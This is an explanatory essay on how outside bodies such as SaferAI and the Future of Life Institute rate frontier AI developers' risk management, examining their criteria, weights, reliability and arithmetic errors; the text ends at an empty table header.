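# Independent Ratings of AI Risk Management: What They Show With and Without a Published Method

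## What an outside rating of AI risk management claims, and what its method consists of

An independent rating of AI risk management is a score, grade or rank that an outside body gives to an AI developer, or to one of its models, for how well the developer handles the dangers of what it builds. The developers covered here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a dozen or so other companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier" models. The dangers range from a chatbot that encourages self-harm to a model that guides an amateur through making a biological weapon. Nearly all the information about how a company handles these dangers is held inside the company, so customers, legislators and journalists want a grade, but a good one is hard to produce.

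Airlines, nuclear plants and banks have practised risk management for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the activities that eliminate a risk or reduce its likelihood and severity to an acceptable level. The paper takes its stages from ISO 31000, the general international standard. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a pathogen. It decides beforehand how much help would be too much (planning), works out how the harm could happen (identification), and has biologists test the model to see how likely and how severe the harm is (analysis). Then it compares the result with the limit it set (evaluation) and, if the model is over the limit, adds safeguards or holds the model back (mitigation). Governance runs through all the stages, because somebody needs the authority to hold the model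 back and somebody else should check that they used it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) groups all this into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, and several raters have since adopted these four categories.

A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it will manage severe risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that all of these frameworks aim to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, but no universal standard fixes that level, so each developer picks its own.

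Twelve companies appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research group that first proposed such policies in 2023. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, nine name conditions under which they would halt a release, and eight name conditions under which they would stop developing a model. (These pledges move. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists four leading developers that have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own.)

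The frameworks began as voluntary documents and are becoming legal obligations. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR (2025), calls for a description of "implemented and planned processes", so a framework mixes what a company does with what it intends to do.

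Outside raters differ in who they are and what they assess. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their study, scores the frameworks and publishes a reason for each score. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade nine companies from A to F. Zach Stein-Perlman built a scorecard called AI Lab Watch. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from a project that began at Stanford University, covers only disclosure, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate assessment from UC Berkeley. Other raters test the models instead of reviewing documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Governments also run assessments, including a US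 federal testing framework whose criteria and results are secret.

### One developer, from practice to headline

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. Its staff test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and they keep each model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) on isolated machines. Last spring the head of safety stopped a launch for six weeks. Everyone at Larkfield knows that the chief executive can overrule her.

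Larkfield then writes its safety framework. It leaves out the isolated machines, since a description would help a thief, and the stopped launch, since investors read these documents. It also leaves out the chief executive's override. It includes a promise of a yearly outside audit, which nobody has commissioned. The document therefore omits some of Larkfield's actual practices and describes one that doesn't yet exist. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores may err in both directions, underrating a developer that does much but writes little and overrating one that writes much but does little. They add that outsiders can't tell the two apart without an independent audit.

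Next the rater decides what to read. SaferAI reads only the framework. The Future of Life Institute also uses research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the nine rated companies answered. Either way, the rater needs a closing date, and anything Larkfield fixes or abandons after that date will not count until the next edition.

A reviewer now scores Larkfield on one criterion, outside audits, using SaferAI's scale, where 25% means "partially addressed" and 50% means "moderately addressed". In its framework, Larkfield firmly promises outside audits but doesn't name an auditor or define the scope. This reviewer gives it 50%, though another might well give 25%. Larkfield has never had an outside audit, and neither score reflects that.

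The rater then combines the criteria. Here are Larkfield's marks and those of an equally invented rival, Tern, in per cent:

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total, equal weights | Total, treatment at 40%, the rest at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 40 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 38 |
| Tern | 35 | 30 | 55 | 36 | 39 | 42.2 |

With equal weights, Larkfield wins by one point. A rater who thinks safeguards matter more than committees, which is a defensible view, puts Tern ahead by four. A different mark on the audit criterion alone could also have put Tern ahead. If that criterion carries a fifth of the governance score, marking it 25% instead of 50% lowers Larkfield's governance score from 70 to 65 and its equal-weight total from 40 to 38.75, just under Tern's.

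The rater then converts the score to a letter. Suppose it gives a C for 40 or more and a D for anything lower. Larkfield gets a C and Tern a D, so a one-point gap that depended on one reviewer's reading of one sentence now looks like a difference in kind. (Real raters have cutoffs like this too. In the AI Safety Index, 2.66 becomes a C+.) A newspaper then runs the headline "Larkfield is safest AI company, watchdog finds". Nobody in this process measured how safe Larkfield's models are, and readers of the headline won't learn that Larkfield scored 40 out of 100.

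Mistakes also occur at this last step. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated story on the AI Safety Index, lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai as fifth and eighth, but the Index ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The story also contradicts itself, since its opening places DeepSeek just behind the seventh-ranked company.

### The parts of a method

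Readers can't tell which risk management practices a headline rating reflects unless they can see how the rater reached it. The rater's method has separate parts, and a rater can publish some and withhold others.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Criteria | See what the rater looked for and what it ignored |
| Weights | Recompute the total, and try other weights |
| Evidence | Check that the quotation or test result exists and is current |
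| Scores on each criterion | Find where a developer gained and lost its marks |
| Reasons | Dispute one judgment without having to dispute the whole rating |
| Each reviewer's marks | See whether an average hides a split |
| Test items | Judge whether the questions are any good |
| Code | Rerun the scoring and look for bugs |
| Funding | Know whom the rater depends on |
| Conflicts of interest | Know which grades to read warily |

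The individual marks matter because reviewers who agree and reviewers who disagree can produce the same average. If six reviewers all give a company 2.0 out of 4, the average is 2.0. It is also 2.0 if three give it 4 and three give it 0, although no reviewer chose that grade. The Future of Life Institute publishes the averages and keeps the individual grades confidential.

Some parts are missing from a published method because they never existed. The same institute sets no fixed weights for the criteria within a domain and lets each expert decide what to stress, so it has no formula to publish. Outsiders therefore can't recompute the resulting grade, though they can still dispute it.

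Raters can have decent reasons to withhold parts of their method. A developer that has the test items can train its model on them, after which the test measures very little. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want assessors' procedures to be transparent and reproducible "wherever feasible", but also want the criteria protected against gaming. These aims conflict, and a rater has to choose between them. It is harder to justify hiding a conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped one of the twelve developers, G42, to write the framework that SaferAI then scored. That does not make the score wrong, but readers should know about it.

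### Reliability, validity, independence, replication

Reliability is the degree to which a second reviewer, using the same method and evidence, would give the same score. If one reviewer gives Larkfield's audit promise 50% and another gives it 25%, that criterion is unreliable. Alaga and colleagues expect their own rubric to have this problem, since it asks graders to judge abstractions such as "robustness" on six tiers from A to F. They expect it to be worst in the middle tiers, where neighbouring grades differ least. Reviewers can discuss their scores and converge, but Alaga and colleagues warn that they may drift towards the most prominent expert's view rather than the best argument. Agreement before discussion is therefore much better evidence of reliability than agreement after it.

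Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named for. A "safety" rating that counted the pages of each developer's framework would be extremely reliable, because any two people would get the same count, but it would not be valid, because the number of pages doesn't measure safety.

It is hard for raters to avoid criteria that reviewers can apply consistently but that miss something important. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, and they concede that a developer could earn marks for defining its danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything in time. Two careful reviewers would agree on that score, and adding ten more would not help, because the criterion covers whether the thresholds are defined and not whether they are low enough.

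A rater is independent if it has nothing to gain or lose from the result. A firm that sells advice to Larkfield and also grades it is not independent. Two ratings are independent of each other only if neither relies on the other's material. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel does the scoring. So if both bodies rank the same framework first, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ratings.

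In a replication, a separate team carries out the rating again and compares results. For example, a university class might take the published criteria and weights, read the same frameworks afresh, and see whether it reaches roughly the same ranking. Adding up the rater's own scores again is worth doing because it catches slips, but it is a weaker check. A successful replication would be good evidence that the rating is reliable, but not that it is valid, since a class that replicated the page-count rating would just count the same pages.

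### Four things a reader may take a grade to mean

Readers could draw at least four conclusions from Larkfield's C: that Larkfield discloses more than Tern, that it promises more, that it does more, and that its models are safe enough. Each conclusion needs its own evidence because none follows from the one before it.

Public documents are enough to rate what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* claims to measure only disclosure. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index and engaged more with the project scored considerably higher. That is fine for a measure of disclosure, since disclosure takes effort, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a measure of how carefully a company manages risk.

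Rating what companies promise requires the text of their frameworks, in versions from the same date, and close attention to wording. "We will pause" is a much stronger commitment than "we may consider pausing," and Stelling and colleagues give the weaker wording a lower score. Partly for that reason, they rank Meta above Google DeepMind (21% to 20%), whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to scope, since the other raters also count things like safety research and reports on particular models. Both rankings could be right because they measure different things, but a reader who sees only "AI safety score" can't tell that.

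Evidence of conduct is much harder to get, because it requires test records, release decisions, interviews with staff, and somebody competent to check them. Public information can reveal that a company broke a promise, but it can rarely show that a company kept one. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the document that reports a model's tests and limits). The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

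Claiming that a developer is "safe enough" requires the most evidence: a stated limit on acceptable risk, tests of the actual models with their safeguards in place, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the remaining harms are. A ranking cannot establish this, because the best of nine developers may still be dangerous and the worst may have a model too weak to hurt anyone. Even stated limits on acceptable risk are mostly missing at present. All twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

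### Rating, audit, certification

A rater can grade Larkfield without its permission, but an auditor needs access to the company. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For frontier developers, they want auditors to have deep access to non-public information. An auditor at Larkfield would ask to see the contract for the yearly outside audit and find that no such contract exists, which no one could learn from reading the framework.

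Audits vary in how much assurance they provide, though, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company supplies, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two infeasible for now. Audits also depend on the company's cooperation, and their conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes it.

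A certifying body attests that a company or product meets a named standard, normally for a fixed term, and can withdraw the certificate later. The result is pass or fail, with no grades or rankings, and a certificate is only as useful as the standard behind it. This is a limitation for frontier AI because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, the drafters of existing standards for managing AI risk, such as ISO/IEC 42001, mostly had narrow, single-purpose systems in mind. Larkfield could honestly hold such a certificate, and a reader would still know very little about whether its next model can help someone make a pathogen.

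## SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks: every score published with its reason

SaferAI publishes its criteria, its weights, the sentences its researchers relied on, and the score on each criterion with the reason for it. It mainly leaves out each reviewer's separate marks. Outsiders can therefore test this rating much more thoroughly than most, and some of the tests below give results that SaferAI doesn't report.

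### Three editions

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, issued its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported the results for six companies. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which was rated "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings would fill a gap until governments did their own assessments. Most of SaferAI's money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The article was later corrected because its first version said SaferAI had done red teaming, which means attacking the models to find flaws, when its researchers had only assessed how the companies did their own.

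For that edition, the researchers read everything the companies had made public, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. They scored three dimensions: risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its account of the edition, that it had left out internal governance for the time being. Because good governance improves everything else a company does, scoring it separately might count the same thing twice.

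The second edition followed in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it had 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers now reviewed the companies' safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published a paper that set out the full method and applied it to twelve developers. They revised the paper in 2026 to mention some newer policies, but did not score them.

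### The standard behind the criteria

The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The framework starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally, the tolerance has two numbers, a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

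A company can't directly measure a new model's yearly probability of causing harm, so it has to translate its risk tolerance into things it can measure. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill, indicates how dangerous the model has become. A key control indicator, such as how often attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed, indicates how well the safeguards work. The company then sets a rule that if the model passes a certain level of danger, the safeguards must reach a certain level of strength. It also needs risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about, with a likelihood and a severity for each. These must show that the remaining risk stays below the tolerance when the company follows the rule. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the company stops developing or deploying the model until they can.

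Campos and colleagues divide the safeguards into three kinds. Containment measures prevent theft of the model, deployment measures prevent users from misusing it, and assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so.

SaferAI argues that companies should put a number on their risk tolerance because they already have one and don't admit it. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a conversation its authors say they encountered quite often. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because a model could still plausibly cause over a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when asked, calls that acceptable because the odds can't go much lower and doing nothing is risky too. Their argument about safeguards was really a disagreement about how much risk to accept, which a framework that names only a capability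 threshold hides. SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where the first probability estimates were poor but forced experts to publish their methods and then improve them.

The argument is good, but it doesn't show that a frontier developer could meet the standard today. Stelling and colleagues say parts of risk analysis for AI may require methods that don't exist yet, and they call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. All twelve developers score 0% on three of the 65 criteria. One requires a fully numerical risk tolerance, another requires a justification for any departure from the tolerances of other industries, and the third requires a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean a company does a third of what it could.

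The standard is also SaferAI's own. Campos and two of his co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, are three of the ratings paper's six authors. The weights do not reflect the view that frontier AI needs a different kind of risk management from a nuclear plant.

### From a sentence to a score

Under criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, SaferAI checks whether the framework defines a risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk it covers. The published checklist requires a clear and explicit statement of the maximum risk the company will accept, and allows the company to state it as a scenario.

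A researcher looks for passages that fit and picks one of seven scores:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework doesn't mention the matter |
| 10% | Bare acknowledgement |
| 25% | Partly addressed, few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

Stelling and colleagues give Meta 75%, the highest score on this criterion. Meta's framework lists the catastrophic outcomes the company aims to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. xAI gets 50%. It sets a numerical limit of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no tolerance level for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind gets 10% because it doesn't define the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm" in its framework and expressly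 declines to set a tolerance level for misaligned models.

The score is then weighted at four levels. The criterion makes up a third of its group, the group 80% of the section on risk tolerance, that section 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, and that dimension a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore counts for about 2.3% of the total, so Meta gains 1.75 points from its list of outcomes and Google DeepMind gains 0.23 from its phrase. This difference of about 1.5 points is larger than Meta's overall lead of about one point over Google DeepMind.

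With the passages and scores side by side, readers can also look for inconsistencies. The next criterion, 2.1.1.2, covers whether a company states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers. OpenAI gets 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although it states no probability. xAI also gives a numerical limit without a probability, but it gets 0%. Stelling and colleagues' discussion of the criterion doesn't explain the difference. Raising xAI's score to 10% would add less than a quarter of a point to its total, but readers can find a difference like this only if the rater publishes its reasons.

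The scale's wording is also flawed. The definition of 50% mentions "evidence of partial implementation", and the definition of 75% says that implementation appears thorough. The researchers read only frameworks, which describe implementation but contain no evidence of it.

### Twelve developers, none above 34%

| | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
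| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

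All scores are percentages, and the four dimensions have equal weight. The median total is 18%. The twelve developers do best at describing who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten scoring 50% or more. They do very badly at looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Nine score 0% on this, and the other three score no more than 10%.

The table covers only developers that published a framework, as they had promised to do at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Six others made the same promise and broke it, so they have no score. Cohere is therefore last in the table but not the worst in the industry by SaferAI's standard. One of the six, Mistral AI, was rated "very weak" in 2024 and has since dropped out of the ranking, which makes it look better than a score of 8% would.

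Companies score higher when they describe their measures in detail. Amazon gets 74% for containment measures, the highest score of all, for nearly three pages on its security infrastructure that even name the encryption standards. xAI says only that it has put appropriate information security standards in place, and gets 0%. Amazon may well have better security than xAI, but the gap between their scores could also come from Amazon just describing its security in more detail.

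Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a developer would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve has on each criterion. They take this as a sign that the low scores could reflect choices rather than limits on what is possible. That is plausible for governance, where the best provisions add up to 75%. But the 54% is probably a bit too high, because it combines the highest score on each criterion. If scores contain some error, the highest of twelve will often be one that a researcher scored too generously. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to developers outside the five that lead in capabilities, and Stelling and colleagues admit that a company may find ambitious promises easier to make when it is under less pressure to carry them out.

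### Anthropic or OpenAI

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and a small change in the weights would reverse the order. Call the weight of governance *g*, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic's scores on those three add up to 88 and OpenAI's to 98, so the totals are:

Anthropic = 49*g* + 88(1 − *g*)/3

OpenAI = 35*g* + 98(1 − *g*)/3

They are equal when 52*g* = 10, that is, when governance weighs about 19%. Below that, OpenAI leads.

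| Weight of governance | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.3 | 32.7 |
| 15% | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| 25% (as published) | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 37.2 | 33.6 |

(The published dimension scores are rounded. Working from the scores on the individual criteria instead, the crossing point comes out nearer 18%.)

A governance weight below 19% is defensible. SaferAI gave governance no weight in 2024, for a reason that still has some merit. A weight above 25% is also defensible, on the grounds that even the best thresholds are worthless if the chief executive can ignore them. Stelling and colleagues say they set the weights by their own assessment of importance, and no calculation could settle whether a quarter or a sixth is right.

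The ranking also depends on which criteria SaferAI includes. One governance criterion is whether a body outside the board of directors oversees decisions about risk. Anthropic gets 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI gets 0%, which makes a difference of almost two points in their total scores. A neighbouring criterion is whether the board has a risk committee, on which OpenAI gets 90% and Anthropic 25%. If SaferAI had asked only about the board, OpenAI would be ahead by about 2.4 points.

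However, Anthropic and OpenAI remain the top two, in either order, for any governance weight from zero to about 80%. The data therefore support ranking these two frameworks above the other ten on SaferAI's criteria, but not ranking one of the two above the other. Nobody could have worked this out from the totals alone, because testing the weights requires the dimension scores, and testing the list of criteria requires the scores on every criterion.

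### Is the rating replicable?

Stelling and colleagues describe their ratings as "transparent and replicable". The ratings are transparent because they publish a score, quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement for each of 780 pairs of developer and criterion. This material runs to more than 100,000 words, about frameworks that total roughly 100 pages. They offer much less evidence that the ratings are replicable.

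One researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another first scored governance. Two more researchers then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. Nobody scored a criterion independently of its first scorer. The account of the process includes no figure for how often the reviewers agreed, and any such figure would describe agreement after discussion, when the reviewers had already seen the scores they were reviewing.

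The division of labour matters because the reviewers checked that scores were consistent between developers, but not between dimensions. If a stricter researcher had given governance scores about 30% lower across the board, OpenAI would be ahead of Anthropic. One researcher's generosity could also explain part of the finding that governance has the highest ceiling, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to the long history of governance practices in other industries. The median scores were close, at 20% for governance and 21% for treatment, so the first scorers can't have differed wildly. Two researchers could have settled the question in an afternoon or two by independently scoring the same fifty pairs.

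Redoing the arithmetic is an easier test, and some of the published scores fail it. For each developer, the sub-score for key risk indicators should be a weighted average of three scores. Naver's three scores are 10%, 0% and 0%, but its published average is 15%, and a weighted average can't be higher than its highest input. NVIDIA's and Cohere's averages have the same problem. The sub-scores for assurance processes are also wrong. The stated weights give Anthropic 16%, but the paper has 14%. All twelve assurance sub-scores match the published figures if the first of the three criteria is weighted at 32% instead of the stated 40%, but the weights then add up to only 92%. The most likely explanation is that a few spreadsheet cells still hold older values or weights. The effect is small, since no developer's total moves by much more than half a point, but that is about half the gap between first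 and second place.

### The same text, scored again

Something close to a second scoring does exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) is a sheet of scores from July 2025, and its criteria and weights are nearly identical to the ones in the paper. The scores are presumably SaferAI's own from its second edition, since the Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from there. Here are the totals for risk identification beside those in the paper:

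| | July 2025 | Paper | Framework changed during the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | No |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | Yes |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | No |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | Yes |

Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, yet Meta's score fell by ten points. Meta's scores for classifying known risks rose slightly, so the loss must come from risk modelling. Working backwards from the July total gives Meta about 70% for risk modelling then, compared with 41% in the paper. OpenAI's score for explaining which risks it leaves out rose from 10% to 50%, even though the same organisation seems to have assessed the same text both times. The researchers may have had good reasons for these changes, such as a stricter checklist or a comparison with more developers. The sheet also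 splits the search for unknown risks into more items than the paper does.

The totals were much steadier. TIME reported them in July 2025 as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. The paper gives 34%, 33%, 21%, 20% and 16%, in the same order. Each total combines 65 scores, so errors in different directions largely cancel. The researchers also knew the earlier totals, which may have contributed to the agreement. The totals are therefore more reliable than the individual scores, but they can still move by a point or two between readings, which is enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

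The changes between the first edition and the second are harder to interpret because the two editions rated different material. Stelling and colleagues switched from all public documents to frameworks alone. In the paper that describes this switch, they also write that they keep their methodology fixed so that readers can follow a company's progress, which can only be true from the second edition on. They had three sound reasons for the switch. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage. Reports on individual models vary so much in detail that the researchers couldn't compare them consistently.

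Anthropic's score fell from 2.2 out of 5, which would be 44%, to 35% in July 2025. Google DeepMind's score fell too, while Meta's rose from 14% to 22% and xAI's from 0% to 18%. TIME relayed several explanations. Anthropic had dropped a commitment on insider threats days before it released its Claude 4 models, which Campos called "very bad process". Campos criticised Google for making few solid commitments and for releasing its Gemini 2.5 model without safety information. SaferAI's researchers also said that some of the differences arose because their method had become more detailed.

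SaferAI did not say how much of the change in scores between its 2024 and 2025 ratings came from the new method. The scale, criteria, dimensions and evidence all changed, and so did the companies' frameworks. To separate the causes, someone would have to score the 2024 documents by the 2025 method. Without that, the only evidence is the pattern of changes, which suggests that the method mattered. The two companies whose scores fell both publish a great deal of safety research, which the second edition stopped counting. Stelling and colleagues mention that Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but the practice now earns credit only if it is in the framework. Anthropic's drop from 44% to 35% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much its risk management got worse. xAI's rise is easier to explain, because it had published almost nothing in 2024 and then published a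 framework.

The best evidence of real change comes from Stelling and colleagues' comparisons of two versions of the same framework under one method. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal councils that oversee decisions, while the third has only an "appropriate governance function". The second version defined one danger threshold as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. The third changed this to accelerating the pace substantially from historical rates, with no number. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In each case the paper lists the old wording, the new wording and the scores that fell, so a reader who thinks the new version is just tidier can add the points back.

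### G42's framework, Google DeepMind's objection and Anthropic's new policy

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, comes third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose in a one-sentence footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but they don't say there who at SaferAI was involved or which passages they worked on.

This could affect the score even if no one cheated, because people who know the checklist will help a client write a document that fits it. G42 is the only one of the twelve with a dedicated risk committee at management level (90%), it has the highest score for outside audits (90%), and its governance score is second only to Anthropic's. If governance counted for less than about 14% of the total, G42 would fall behind Meta. Outsiders can use the published quotations to check whether G42's text deserves its scores, which isn't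 possible with most conflicts of interest, but SaferAI could still have had someone else score this one framework.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the July 2025 ratings did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. The reply also covered the Future of Life Institute's grades, which came out on the same day. The objection is correct about SaferAI's method. Stelling and colleagues' answer is that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document in public, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair answer if the score is a judgment on the document, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Google DeepMind handles risk worse than Meta does.

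A company can also revise its framework to fit what it has already done. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Someone rating the framework can lower xAI's scores for the missing thresholds, but has no criterion that covers the release of a model that exceeded them.

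SaferAI gives higher scores to firm promises, but not everyone accepts that they make a framework better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the contrary view that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, citing Holden Karnofsky's essay on Anthropic's latest policy. Loose wording may be sensible in a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but it defeats the purpose of one meant to let legislators and the public hold the company to its commitments, the use assumed in California's Senate Bill 53. SaferAI scores frameworks as tools for outside accountability, so a company that wrote its framework mainly for internal learning will score badly.

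Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in SaferAI's ranking, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 replaced it in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and removed Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues count in its favour. Under the old version, Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion about halting development, which contributed 1.6 points to its total. If the new version scored 10% there and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and OpenAI would lead. Other scores may well have gone up, so the new policy's rank won't be known until somebody scores it by the same criteria.

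## The AI Safety Index: published evidence, confidential individual grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded Anthropic's newer policy, which lacks the unilateral promise to pause. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the panel behind its AI Safety Index raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B-. Yet one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other reviewers may have thought the rest of the new policy made up for the lost promise, or they may have disagreed sharply and their grades averaged B-. Outsiders can't tell, because the institute publishes a great deal of evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

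### From evidence to grade

The first index appeared in November 2024, when seven experts assessed six companies. The institute published the second in July 2025 and the third in December 2025. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, appeared in July 2026 and covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and, for the first time, France's Mistral.

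The AI Safety Index groups its 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and who carries them out. Current harms combines scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with each company's record of serious incidents and its military work. The four indicators for safety frameworks match SaferAI's four dimensions. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability is mostly about whistleblowers. Information sharing covers topics ranging from a company's lobbying to the instructions it gives its models.

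The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The staff then arranged everything into grading sheets, with a definition of each indicator, the reason it matters, the relevant laws and an entry for each company. The sheets fill about 85 pages of the report, so readers can see what the reviewers saw.

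Seven volunteer reviewers graded from these sheets. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade, based on absolute standards, in the domains that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

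Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, one on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

The AI Safety Index has 54 letter grades for domains and nine totals, but no scores for individual indicators. SaferAI, by comparison, gave its twelve developers 780 separate scores. Readers of the index can check the facts the reviewers were given, but they can't see how a reviewer got from 85 pages of facts to a particular grade.

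Checking the facts is still valuable. One of the report's findings is that no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model under assessment. Such a trial measures whether people with access to a model get better at something dangerous. But the grading sheet for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial. That trial probably tested the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, since the sheet also draws on that model's report. A reader can look this up and decide whether the finding is fair.

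### No overall grade above C+

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
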